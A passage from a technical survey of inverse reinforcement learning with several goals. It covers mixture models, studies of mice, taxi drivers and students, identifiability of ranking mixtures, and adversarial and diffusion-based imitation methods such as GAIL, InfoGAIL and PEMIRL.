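*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) relies on this assumption more heavily. Its method, CoMI-IRL, sorts demonstrations entirely by behaviour, then learns a reward for each group. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found 12 groups because the arm could reach each target with its elbow up or down, even though the true reward depended only on how close the fingertip was to the target.

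Mone and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards with EPIC, which is unaffected by shaping and scale. It is 0 for equivalent reward functions and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. The rewards for the 12 groups were 0.71 from the true ones on average, apparently because each penalised the other elbow position. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which groups shared a target.

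Even perfect sorting does not guarantee the right rewards. CoMI-IRL sorted every demonstration correctly in three of the other tasks, but its best distances there were 0.34, 0.37 and 0.56. A mixture model splits the problem into several ordinary IRL problems, each with all the difficulties of learning from a single demonstrator.

A learner does worse when it assumes the wrong number of groups. Bighashdel and colleagues varied the number of true goals from one to six, and found that learners limited to two groups or fixed at five did worse than one that adjusted the number as it went. A learner with too few groups has to pool demonstrators who disagree, while one with too many has less data for each reward.

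The results for changing goals are mixed. Zhu and colleagues simulated a walker that headed for one corner of a grid but sometimes gave up after hitting a barrier and turned back. Their method closely tracked when the walker gave up, while an earlier method that assumes gradual change did not. Sheng and colleagues made the walker's frustration build up with every barrier. For the goal of turning back, PRISM's average error in the value of each state was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for Zhu and colleagues' method and 6.74 for a single reward. But for the original goal, the single reward had the smallest error, 2.06, compared with 2.40 for PRISM.

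MSRD had the clearest success at recovering a shared goal. Chen and colleagues trained simulated agents to balance a pendulum in 20 styles, such as leaning left or right. MSRD's task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true task reward, compared with 0.51 for adversarial IRL on the pooled data. With a one-legged robot that could hop or crawl, the correlations were 0.94 for MSRD and 0.89 for adversarial IRL. But the researchers had trained these agents on the sum of a task reward and a style reward, exactly as MSRD assumes.

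### Mice, taxi drivers and students

With real people and animals, researchers have to judge the results by how well they predict behaviour and how much sense they make.

Zhu and colleagues fitted models to recordings of mice exploring a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. For mice that had been short of water, a model with two goals gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. Under one goal, which the researchers called "thirsty", the mice headed for the water. Under the other, called "tired", they returned to the entrance. Mice with plenty of water also seemed to have two goals, but "exploring" replaced "thirsty".

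Sheng and colleagues reanalysed the data from the thirsty mice and reported three goals, finding water, going home and exploring, which an earlier method, SWIRL, had also found. The data do not clearly support three over other numbers. On recordings it had not trained on, PRISM typically gave a mouse's actual move a probability of 42% with one goal, 52% with three and 59% with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the improvement slowed after that and partly to allow a comparison with SWIRL.

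They also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It divided the recordings into four "intentions", which the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. Predictions kept improving up to six, the largest number they tried, but with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. (PRISM's network received the current action as part of its input, so some of the improvement may come from choosing a goal after seeing what the person did.)

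These four segments are recognisable and could be useful for training robots, but they are probably not four different goals. Someone who reaches for a cup, grips it and carries it to a shelf may want the same thing throughout. A single reward for having the cup on the shelf would explain all three steps, as long as the learner's description of the situation included whether the person was holding the cup.

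Snoswell and colleagues studied taxi routes in Porto, on a map with nearly 300,000 road segments. They estimated that the drivers fell into about three groups. Between 85% and 90% of drivers seemed to prefer roads with higher speed limits, and the rest differed in which kinds of road and parts of the city they preferred. The groups overlapped too much for the researchers' theorem to apply. The preferences also may not be the drivers' own, since a passenger's request can determine the route.

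Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on ten people who guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. The robot learned all three and hit 83% of the balls it received. The shared reward averaged 1.48 for successful shots and 1.28 when the researchers altered the recordings so that the ball missed. This suggests that the shared reward captured something about the task. However, the styles came from the researchers' instructions rather than the participants' own preferences.

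More recent work applies mixtures to education and medicine. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, used EM to group 53 demonstrations in which students decided how to work through problems in a computer tutor. The resulting model predicted students' decisions better than methods that assumed a single reward. A later version, which also let goals change within a demonstration, outperformed the alternatives on the tutor data and on three sets of clinical records. These are tests of prediction, and the students' and clinicians' goals remain unknown. Islam also ran a classroom trial in which a learned policy improved test scores, but that policy did not use a mixture.

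### A different goal or less skill?

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues asked a volunteer to imitate four driving styles, including "Student", which avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road. A real student driver might leave the road just as often while trying hard to stay on it. The researchers knew that their volunteer was leaving the road on purpose, but a learning algorithm given only the driving data would not have that information.

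*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) describes the general form of this ambiguity, in which demonstrations can come from people doing different tasks or from different experts attempting the same task. It builds assumptions about how the tasks or experts are related into the prior. Most mixture models assume that everyone is equally skilled, so they attribute differences between demonstrators to goals even when skill is the cause. ILEED, which estimates each demonstrator's expertise, assumes a shared goal and can make the opposite mistake.

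MSRD and IRLEED, the method that gives each demonstrator a bias, use almost the same equation. Both add a personal term to a shared reward and penalise large values of that term. IRLEED then removes the term as an error, while MSRD keeps it as a preference. For the two drivers who act as if w were 1.5 and 2.5, both methods might settle on a shared value of 2. A car serving the second driver should then use w = 2 under IRLEED and w = 2.5 under MSRD. But Chen and colleagues suggest that the personal terms in their method, MSRD, might capture suboptimal behaviour.

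The same question arises in another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Nine thirsty mice repeatedly chose between two spouts. Only one gave water at a time, and the researchers changed which one once a mouse was choosing well. The model found three "intentions". Under "exploitation", mice stayed with a spout that worked and left one that didn't, and 86% of their choices were correct. Under "exploration", they tended to switch spouts whether or not the last choice had been rewarded, and 56% were correct. Under "disengaged", they chose at random after an error, and 64% were correct.

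A disengaged mouse may have lost interest in water, or it may want water as much as ever but have stopped paying attention, which would change its skill but not its goal. Likewise, exploring could be a goal in itself or a way to find out which spout works. The reward functions describe what the mice did in each case, but they don't show which explanation is right.

More varied behaviour can sometimes help. Suppose a driver chooses between fast and slow, and separately between staying on the road and leaving it. A skilled driver values going fast at 4 more than going slow, and staying on the road at 6 more than leaving it. The Boltzmann model predicts:

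| Driver | Goes fast | Stays on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, cares about both (b = 1) | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Clumsy, with the same goals (b = 0.25) | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| Skilled, but doesn't mind leaving the road | 98.2% | 50% |
| Wants to stay on the road, but can't steer | 98.2% | 50% |

A generally clumsy driver is less reliable at everything, whereas a driver with a different goal makes only some choices differently, so the learner can tell them apart. It can't tell the driver with a different goal from one who is unskilled only at steering. Assuming one noise parameter for all of a driver's choices would rule out the second explanation, even if it is correct.

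Information about outcomes may also help. Islam found that adding weaker demonstrations made the learned policies worse when the demonstrations weren't ranked by quality, but improved the results when they were. Such a ranking depends on a view about what people should want, though. If students are ranked by how much they learn, a student who wants to finish quickly will look unskilled.

Changing the difficulty of the task might work better. On a wide, empty road, the driver who can't steer should manage to stay on the road, while the one who doesn't mind leaving it will probably still leave. This test assumes that an easier road changes the driver's skill but not the driver's goal.

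## Can rankings separate goals that comparisons mix up?

A mixture model can't distinguish two opposed groups of drivers from a single group that hardly cares about speed if the data contain only one anonymous choice per driver. Methods like T-REX, which learn from pairs of attempts at a task, have the same problem when the people comparing the attempts want different things. Ranking more than two attempts at once can help, because all the choices within a ranking come from the same person.

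*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to robots. In its main example, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, and adding a banana may knock something off. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but is for toys. People can reasonably disagree about where the banana should go.

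Myers and colleagues ask for rankings because most people find it hard to demonstrate a task with a robot arm. They don't group the answers by person, since one person may have different goals at different times. For example, a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

### Two opposed groups

Suppose half the people rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Whichever two options the learner asks about, half the people will choose each. The result is the same if half rank them B, C, A and the rest A, C, B, or if everyone chooses by tossing a coin.

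Full rankings distinguish these cases. The first population produces only the orders A, B, C and C, B, A. The second produces only B, C, A and A, C, B, and the coin-tossers produce all six orders. The difference matters to a robot looking for a compromise, because everyone's second choice is B in the first population and C in the second.

Real people also make mistakes when they rank things. Myers and colleagues allow for this with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices with b = 1. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what is left, and so on. The probability of ranking K items in the order x₁, x₂, …, x_K is

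P(x₁, …, x_K | R) = Π exp(R(xᵢ)) / ( exp(R(xᵢ)) + … + exp(R(x_K)) )

where the product runs over the positions i. Someone who values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 picks A first with probability 0.665, then B over C with probability 0.731. This person therefore gives the order A, B, C with probability 0.486, and the reverse order with probability 0.024.

When several groups supply rankings, the learner averages this probability over the groups, weighted by their shares, as in a mixture of demonstrations. Suppose half the people value A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 1 and 2. Every pairwise comparison still splits 50-50. But the orders A, B, C and C, B, A each make up 25.5% of the rankings, and the other four make up 12.2% each. If people ranked at random, each order would make up 16.7%.

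### How long does a ranking have to be?

Rankings of three items can show that people aren't answering at random, but they may not show what the groups want. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that two different pairs of groups can produce exactly the same rankings of three items. Their proof gives a recipe for building examples. In this one, everyone likes B and C equally, and people differ only in how often they put A first:

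| Population | One group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% of people, who put A first 40% of the time | 30% of people, who put A first 80% of the time |
| Second | 20% of people, who put A first 20% of the time | 80% of people, who put A first 60% of the time |

In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Since B and C are interchangeable, each of the six orders has the same frequency in both populations. Yet everyone in the first population likes A best, while a fifth of the second population likes it least.

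Rankings of four or more items always identify two groups. Zhao and colleagues show that rankings of fewer than 2M items do not always identify M groups. A ranking of 2M items contains 2M − 1 successive choices, the same number a learner needs from each driver to separate M groups of drivers.

They also prove a weaker guarantee that covers many more groups. If K is at least 6, rankings of K items are "generically" enough to identify M groups when

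M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial. For K = 6, (6 − 2)/2 = 2 and 2! = 2, so the guarantee covers two groups. Rankings of eight items cover six groups, and rankings of ten cover 24. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as four items are already enough for two groups.

"Generically" means that exceptions exist but have measure zero, so if we drew the groups' rewards and shares at random, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. The guarantee doesn't cover how much data the learner needs. A population very close to an exception is identifiable in principle, but telling it apart from the alternatives may take an enormous number of rankings. The guarantee also assumes that people rank things as the Plackett–Luce model predicts.

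Even the weaker guarantee does not cover every published result. In 2008 Gormley and Murphy sorted Irish voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither of their own positive results applies to four blocs and five candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that anonymous pairwise comparisons can also generically identify two groups if there are at least five items. Four items are too few because they form only six pairs, so the learner observes six proportions but has seven unknowns: three relative rewards for each group and the share of people in one group. Five items give ten proportions and nine unknowns.

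Two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences are one of the exceptions. Myers and colleagues' claim that comparison-based methods cannot be extended to several goals is true only in the sense that such exceptions exist. But learning is also hard near an exception. If the groups were split 51% to 49%, every comparison would come out within one percentage point of even, and the learner would need roughly 10,000 answers about a single pair just to detect that people weren't answering at random. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that a learner cannot in general recover even the average of people's rewards from anonymous preferences.

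### Cheaper questions

*Modeling Preferences* (2023) notes that ranking many items puts a high cognitive load on people. Shorter answers are sometimes enough. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that with four or more items, a learner can identify two groups if people rank only their top three, or rank only their top two and also answer pairwise comparisons.

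One choice from three options may be enough to separate the goals. In the example with two opposed groups, half the people would pick A from the full set, half would pick C, and nobody would pick B. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices identify the whole distribution of preferences, given data from unlimited people. The theorem requires that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough between options, and that what people want does not affect which options they see. It also excludes distributions with very long tails. Zhao and colleagues' example doesn't contradict this result, because it involves only three fixed items, while here the learner asks about many different sets of three.

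Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea by training language models on one choice from each of a set of simulated people, who had one of three personalities. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. They trained several models and picked the one that best suited each personality. For the two opposites, these models agreed with the personality's preferences 58.4% of the time when people had chosen from three options, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when they had chosen from two. For the third personality, which had no opposite, agreement was slightly lower with three options (63.4%) than with two (65.1%). The third option therefore seems to have helped where the theory predicts, but not by much. Models trained using information about each person's personality reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposites.

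Asking the same person the same question twice is another way to find stable disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that

P(two people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = τ/2

where τ measures how much people's average answers differ, from 0 to 1. Take equal numbers of drivers with w = 2 and w = −2. Two randomly chosen drivers disagree half the time, but the same driver makes different choices only 3.5% of the time, so τ is 0.93. If all the drivers were tossing coins, both probabilities would be 50% and τ would be 0.

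People who like both options equally but have to pick one also look as if they choose at random, so Saravanan and colleagues suggest letting them decline to choose. Their method, which they tested only on synthetic data, assumes that a person's two answers are linked only by that person's preferences. People who remember their first answer would therefore look more decided than they are. A high τ also doesn't establish that people want different things, because a driver who wrongly believes that the left lane is faster would give the same answer every time.

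### Inferring the groups and choosing what to ask

Myers and colleagues describe each attempt by a list of features and assume that each group's reward is a weighted sum of them. The unknowns are the groups' weights and shares, which we can call θ together. Before seeing any rankings, the learner treats all divisions into groups as equally likely and draws each group's weights from a bell curve around 0. Bayes' rule then gives

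P(θ | rankings) ∝ P(θ)·Π P(xₜ | θ)

where the product runs over the rankings xₜ received so far.

The learner cannot calculate this distribution exactly, so it takes samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk through possible values of θ that spends more time at the more probable ones. A single walk explored the distribution's peaks unevenly, so Myers and colleagues run 100 walks and keep only the last point of each. Unlike expectation-maximisation, which produces one estimate, this method also represents the remaining uncertainty about θ.

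The learner uses that uncertainty to decide what to ask next. It looks for the set of attempts with the highest information gain,

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | θ) ]

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the ranking it will receive, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew every group's reward and share. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer now but could if it knew what people wanted. Six nearly identical attempts score badly because the people ranking them would be guessing too. An older criterion called volume removal tends to choose such questions.

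A set of 1,000 recorded attempts contains more than a thousand trillion possible groups of six, so the learner starts from one group, swaps one attempt at a time, and keeps the best group it finds. It also chooses each question without planning for later ones, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce a sequence of questions far worse than the best one.

### Tests with simulated experts

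Myers and colleagues first simulated 100 pairs of experts with random rewards and random shares of the answers. Each pair ranked 15 randomly chosen sets of six attempts. A learner with two reward functions became more accurate as it saw more rankings. The median error of a learner with a single reward function stayed about the same, and its average error rose because it did very badly when the two experts wanted very different things.

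The single reward function could not have had the lower error in this test, because error was the sum of its squared distances from both experts' true weights, which can never be less than half the squared distance between those two sets of weights. The more informative result is that 15 rankings were enough for the two-reward learner to improve. The setup somewhat favored this learner, since the simulated experts followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly and their rewards came from the distribution the learner assumed.

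Myers and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain made learning faster than choosing them at random or by volume removal. They compared the methods using 75 pairs of simulated experts and two sets of attempts, one from the spacecraft game Lunar Lander and one of a Fetch robot putting a banana on a shelf. In Lunar Lander, information gain needed about 35% less data than random questions and 60% less than volume removal to predict rankings equally well. For the robot, it needed about 25% less than either. It also recovered the true weights more accurately in Lunar Lander, but the difference was not significant for the robot.

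Myers and colleagues then trained agents to play Lunar Lander using the inferred rewards. Agents earned more of the true reward when the learner had chosen its questions by information gain. In Lunar Lander, choosing questions this way also improved prediction and recovery of the goal, which the researchers measured separately from performance. All of these tests used simulated experts.

Another simulation had five groups, although rankings of six items guarantee identifiability for only two. Choosing questions actively still helped a great deal. Learners that assumed five or seven groups predicted rankings best, and only the learner that assumed one group did much worse. Assuming too many groups may therefore do little harm to predictions, but when a learner fits seven reward functions to five groups, at least two of them don't correspond to a separate goal.

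### Rankings from real people

In the first user study, 24 people ranked Lunar Lander recordings. For each ranking, the researchers told them to prefer either soft landings on the pad (with probability 0.6) or staying in the air as long as possible (with probability 0.4). The learner had no information about which instruction the person had received. In the second study, 26 people ranked videos of the Fetch robot by their own preferences. They took part in pairs, and the learner had no information about which of the two had given each ranking.

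Each person in the first study and each pair in the second ranked 15 sets chosen by information gain, 15 random sets, and ten more for testing. In Lunar Lander, the learner predicted the test rankings as well after nine or ten sets chosen by information gain as after 15 random ones, a reduction of about 35%. With the robot, the reduction was about 10%, and the two methods predicted about equally well by the end.

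Actively chosen questions may not work as well with other groups of people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several active methods on comparisons from online workers, and none did better than random questions. The paper designs its method for one person's answers and leaves learning from several people to future work.

The evidence from real people is weaker on whether two reward functions are better than one. Myers and colleagues used the random rankings to compare their model with a simple single-reward method. The table gives the average log probability that each method assigned to the test rankings, where higher is better. Guessing evenly among the 720 possible orders of six items would score −6.58.

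| Method | Lunar Lander | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | −6.58 | −6.58 |
| One reward function | −8.23 | −5.21 |
| Two reward functions | −5.91 | −4.70 |

In Lunar Lander, the two-reward model clearly outperformed the single-reward method, but it typically gave the correct order only about twice the probability that random guessing would. The single-reward method did worse than guessing, but it was a weak baseline because it used only the top item of each ranking and could not adjust the overall size of its weights. In the robot study, the difference between one and two reward functions was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The advantage was therefore clear only when the researchers had assigned two conflicting goals, not when people had their own preferences. However, the robot study had only 13 pairs, and some of them may have agreed about the shelves.

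Myers and colleagues judged the models in both studies only by how well they predicted the test rankings. They didn't measure whether the learner had recovered what people wanted, although they had information they could have used to do so. In Lunar Lander, they knew which instruction each person had received, so they could have checked whether one inferred reward favoured soft landings and the other long flights. In the robot study, participants had stated their preferences between the shelves on a form before they began.

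The learner also has to know the number of groups in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers, and the model in *Modeling Preferences* estimates the number of groups along with their preferences. A learner could instead fit a separate reward function to each person, as in *Improving through Interaction* (2026), which uses rankings to learn an individual user's preferences for robot behaviour. This avoids guessing the number of groups, but each person has to supply enough rankings, and if someone's goals change, their reward function would still mix those goals together.

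Myers and colleagues acknowledge that each reward function in the mixture may have its own ambiguity. As with demonstrations, for example, a group that ranks more carefully will seem to have stronger preferences. The choice of features also limits what the learner can infer. The researchers described Lunar Lander flights by eight features, such as the final vertical speed and how far the spacecraft tilted. A participant trying to reward soft landings might have judged softness mostly by whether the spacecraft stayed upright. The learner would then infer a preference for upright flight and still predict that person's rankings well.

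## Do generative models of diverse behaviour recover goals?

A model can predict people's rankings well without identifying what they want, and a model that reproduces their behaviour can have the same weakness. People who share a goal may behave differently. For example, two commuters might drive to the same office, one by the motorway and the other by the coast road, if both routes take half an hour and neither commuter minds which one they use. People may also behave alike for different reasons, as when two drivers slow down outside a school, one to protect the children and the other because of a speed camera.

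A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. A perfect model of these four drivers would produce two ways of getting to the office and one way of passing the school. Mixtures fitted by expectation-maximisation give each group a reward function from the start, but most of the models in this section start by modelling behaviour. Some add a latent variable, which researchers often call an "intention".

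We can test a generative model of diverse behaviour by checking whether it reproduces every kind of behaviour in the data, whether its latent variable matches goals the researchers already know, and whether a reward taken from it still works when the environment changes. Passing one test is only weak evidence that the model would pass the others.

### Learning from a discriminator

A learner that only has to act like the demonstrator may not need a reward function. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, support this with a theorem about maximum causal entropy IRL. If the learner can use any reward function without a penalty for complexity, the policy that optimises the inferred reward visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does. The reward is only a step towards matching these frequencies, so their method, GAIL, skips inferring the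 reward and matches the frequencies directly.

GAIL trains two neural networks against each other. One is the imitator's policy π. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the imitator and not from the demonstrations. Training looks for the solution of

min over π, max over D of E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_demo[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

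where the first average is over the imitator's behaviour, the second is over the demonstrations, and λ is the weight of an entropy bonus. The networks take turns. The discriminator gets better at telling the two sources apart, then the imitator practises with −log D(s, a) as its reward, so it earns more for actions that look like the demonstrator's.

Suppose the driver goes fast 98.2% of the time and an imitator starts by choosing at random. The best possible discriminator gives D(fast) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.982) = 0.34 and D(slow) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.018) = 0.97. The reward is therefore 1.09 for fast and 0.04 for slow, so the imitator learns to speed up. Once it also goes fast 98.2% of the time, D is 0.5 for both actions and the final reward is 0.69 for both, even though the driver's preference for speed hasn't changed.

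Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Before that point, it only corrects the current imitator. For example, if the imitator went fast 99.9% of the time, going slow would earn a higher reward than going fast. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) likewise notes that a converged discriminator cannot train a new policy from scratch.

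### How behaviours disappear

An imitator that matched the frequencies exactly would keep every kind of behaviour, but in practice GAIL often drops some, which researchers call mode collapse. Suppose half the drivers overtake on the left and half on the right, and the imitator has learned to overtake only on the left. The best discriminator gives D(left) = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, which earns a reward of 0.41. Overtaking on the right would earn far more, since D is 0 there, but the imitator has to try it to find out. It changes its steering in small steps, and the steering angles between left and right lead into the car ahead, which no demonstration does. The imitator can therefore keep overtaking on the left indefinitely.

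The form of the policy can make the problem worse. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, draw each steering angle from a bell curve, whose single peak cannot favour both left and right in the same situation. In their driving simulator, GAIL overtook on the right, then swung suddenly to the left after passing the other car. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scores each moment separately. The imitator could match many of the moments from left-hand overtaking without ever overtaking on the left.

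InfoGAIL gives the policy an additional input, a code c drawn at random for each drive. Since the policy could simply ignore the code, another network, Q, tries to guess it from the driving, and the policy earns a bonus when the guess is good:

min over π and Q, max over D of E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_demo[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λ₁L(π, Q) − λ₂H(π)

L(π, Q) = E[ log Q(c | s, a) ] + H(c)

L is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the driving. With two equally likely codes, H(c) = log 2 = 0.69. If the car drives in the same way under both codes, Q can only give each a probability of 0.5, so L = −0.69 + 0.69 = 0. If the driving always reveals the code, L rises to 0.69. The discriminator still penalises driving that doesn't resemble the demonstrations, so the policy can usually earn the bonus most easily by using one code for each kind of driving in the data.

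Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) independently developed almost the same method in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. They wanted a policy that is hard to predict on average but easy to predict once the code is known. They call this code the latent intention.

In tests by Hausman and colleagues, a simulated arm learned to reach two targets, one for each code, while GAIL without the bonus reached only one. A two-legged robot learned from demonstrations of running forwards, running backwards and jumping. With GAIL alone it jumped whatever the code, but with the bonus it did all three about as well as the demonstrators. A humanoid robot learned to balance and run forwards, but was worse at running backwards. When the code was continuous, so that the learner had to discover the number of targets, it found both targets when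 there were two, but only two when there were four.

InfoGAIL also requires the user to specify in advance how common each code is. Suppose 60% of drivers overtake on the left, but the two codes are set to be equally likely. If one code always produces left overtakes, the other must produce them 20% of the time to match the overall 60%.

Labels can remove some of this guesswork. In *Triple-GAIL* (2020), Fei, Wang and colleagues train a selector alongside the policy and the discriminator. The selector picks a label for the current situation, the policy acts on the label, and the discriminator judges the state, action and label together. The researchers used 150 recordings of real motorway drivers, which they had labelled by rule as changing lane to the left, keeping lane, or changing lane to the right. The last three columns of the table measure how far the cars' positions differed from the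 recorded ones, so lower is better:

| Method | Drives without a collision | Left | Keep lane | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 73.9% | 1,764 | 1,893 | 606 |
| Labels, with a selector trained separately | 65.5% | 1,297 | 1,892 | 977 |
| Triple-GAIL | 80.9% | 447 | 685 | 392 |

Triple-GAIL was closest to the recordings for all three manoeuvres, so it reproduced varied behaviour better than the alternatives. Its positions were still some way from the real drivers', and about one drive in five ended in a collision.

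### What the codes stand for

Li and colleagues checked InfoGAIL's codes against 80 human drives in which the driver overtook another car. The codes matched the side on which the driver overtook for 81.9% of the recorded moments. Guessing would give 50%, a standard clustering method got 55.4%, and an image classifier trained on the correct labels got 90.8%. InfoGAIL's result is good for a method that had no labels. But the side on which someone overtakes is a behaviour, and every driver may have had the same goal of getting past the other car.

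Triple-GAIL's selector chose the right manoeuvre 90.7% of the time, but drivers can make the same manoeuvre for different goals. One may move left to overtake a lorry and another to let a car join the motorway. In a second experiment, Fei and colleagues trained Triple-GAIL on a strategy game, using demonstrations of two strategies. Both were aimed at winning, but each worked well against a different opponent. Triple-GAIL won 73.9% and 68.3% of its games against the two opponents, compared with 60.4% and 52.4% for GAIL.

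The bonus for recoverable codes can create differences that the demonstrator never showed. Hausman and colleagues gave their method two codes and demonstrations of an arm reaching a single target in one consistent way, using only some of the recorded moments to leave the learner more freedom. The method learned two different paths to the target, because different paths make the code easier to guess. A researcher who saw only the result might think the demonstrator had two intentions.

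A code is therefore likely to separate the commuter who takes the motorway from the one who takes the coast road, although both want the same thing. It cannot separate the drivers outside the school, who behave alike, because Q receives only their behaviour as input. Giving the learner more codes will not help with the school drivers, and may make it split the commuters further.

Hausman and colleagues' experiment with an arm and several targets is the clearest case in which codes matched known goals. The codes matched because the demonstrations differed only in which target was the goal.

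### Rewards for a changed environment

If the motorway closed, both commuters would take the coast road, which would show that they share a goal. The drivers outside the school have different goals, and they would start to drive differently from each other if the speed camera were removed. A learner that has found the right rewards should predict what the drivers do in both cases.

Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL changes GAIL's discriminator so that it contains a reward. With D now standing for the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, they set

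D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s) )

where π is the imitator's current policy and f is the function to be learned. When the imitator matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But that requires exp(f) = π, so f = log π(a | s), which does vary between actions.

This is the reward built only from observed frequencies, and it need not work anywhere else. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term:

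f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb potential shaping, such as the motorway bonus. g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and the environment meets a further condition on how its states connect. A preference for speed can be written as a reward that depends only on the state only if the state includes the car's speed.

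Adversarial IRL assumes one reward for all the demonstrations. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, extend it to demonstrators with different tasks. Their method, PEMIRL, learns a reward f(s, a, m), where m is a latent task, and a network q(m | τ) that infers the task from a whole demonstration τ. It maximises

−E[ KL( p_demo(τ | m) ‖ p_f(τ | m) ) ] + E[ log q(m | τ) ]

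where p_f(τ | m) is the probability of behaving as in τ under the reward for task m. The first term is largest when the reward explains the demonstrations of each task. The second is large when behaviour that follows from the reward makes the task easy to infer. InfoGAIL has a similar bonus, but there the code affects only the policy. In PEMIRL the reward itself has to change with m. Some reward models for text use a latent variable in a similar way, to represent the user.

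Yu and colleagues tested this in a maze with a barrier. After training on many targets, each learner saw one demonstration of reaching a new target. The researchers then moved the barrier to the other side, so that the demonstrated route no longer worked. They compared PEMIRL with adversarial IRL and with a version of InfoGAIL that could also infer the task from one demonstration. Scores closer to 0 are better, and the demonstrator scored −5.21 in the original maze and −5.37 in the new one:

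| Method | Learned policy, original maze | Learned policy, barrier moved | New policy trained on the learned reward, barrier moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL | −18.15 | Not given | −29.07 |
| InfoGAIL version | −7.66 | −29.40 | −29.72 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | −28.93 | −9.04 |

InfoGAIL and PEMIRL performed almost equally well in the original maze, and their policies failed equally badly when the barrier moved. Only PEMIRL had learned where the demonstrator was going, but this didn't show until the researchers trained new policies. For InfoGAIL, they had to use the discriminator's output as the reward, and by then it was nearly the same everywhere. Adversarial IRL had learned an average reward for all the targets.

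The same happened with a four-legged robot that had to walk forwards or backwards, depending on the demonstration. After Yu and colleagues shortened and disabled two of its legs, a policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored 153, the demonstrator scored 331, and all the alternatives scored below 0.

This is the best evidence here that a generative model can recover several goals, but the tasks were favourable. The demonstrators were agents trained on the true rewards, and they differed only in where they were going. If they had also differed in style, m could have represented style too. PEMIRL might give the two commuters separate rewards, one for being on the motorway and one for being on the coast road. It would probably give the drivers outside the school a single reward, which would be wrong for at least one of them once the camera was gone.

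### Diffusion and flow models

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which can represent several behaviours without a code. During training, the learner adds random noise to recorded actions, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. At a junction where half the recorded drivers turn left and half turn right, some samples of starting noise lead to a left turn and others to a right turn. In flow matching, a related technique, the network learns to move random points step by step until they are distributed like the data.

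A diffusion model learns in which direction to change an action to make it more probable, which is the gradient of log π(a | s). Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, point out that for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator this gradient contains information about the goal:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = (1/α)·∇ₐ Qsoft(s, a)

The policy is exp(Qsoft/α) divided by a normalising term. Taking the gradient of the policy's logarithm with respect to the action removes that term, because it does not depend on the action. Ji and colleagues' method, EnergyFlow, trains a network that outputs a single number, the energy, for each state and action, and uses the gradient of the energy to remove the noise. An ordinary diffusion network outputs the denoising direction itself, and these directions may be inconsistent, implying a preference for a₁ over a₂, a₂ over a₃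 and a₃ over a₁. EnergyFlow rules out such cycles because it gives each action in a state a single energy, and numbers can always be ranked consistently.

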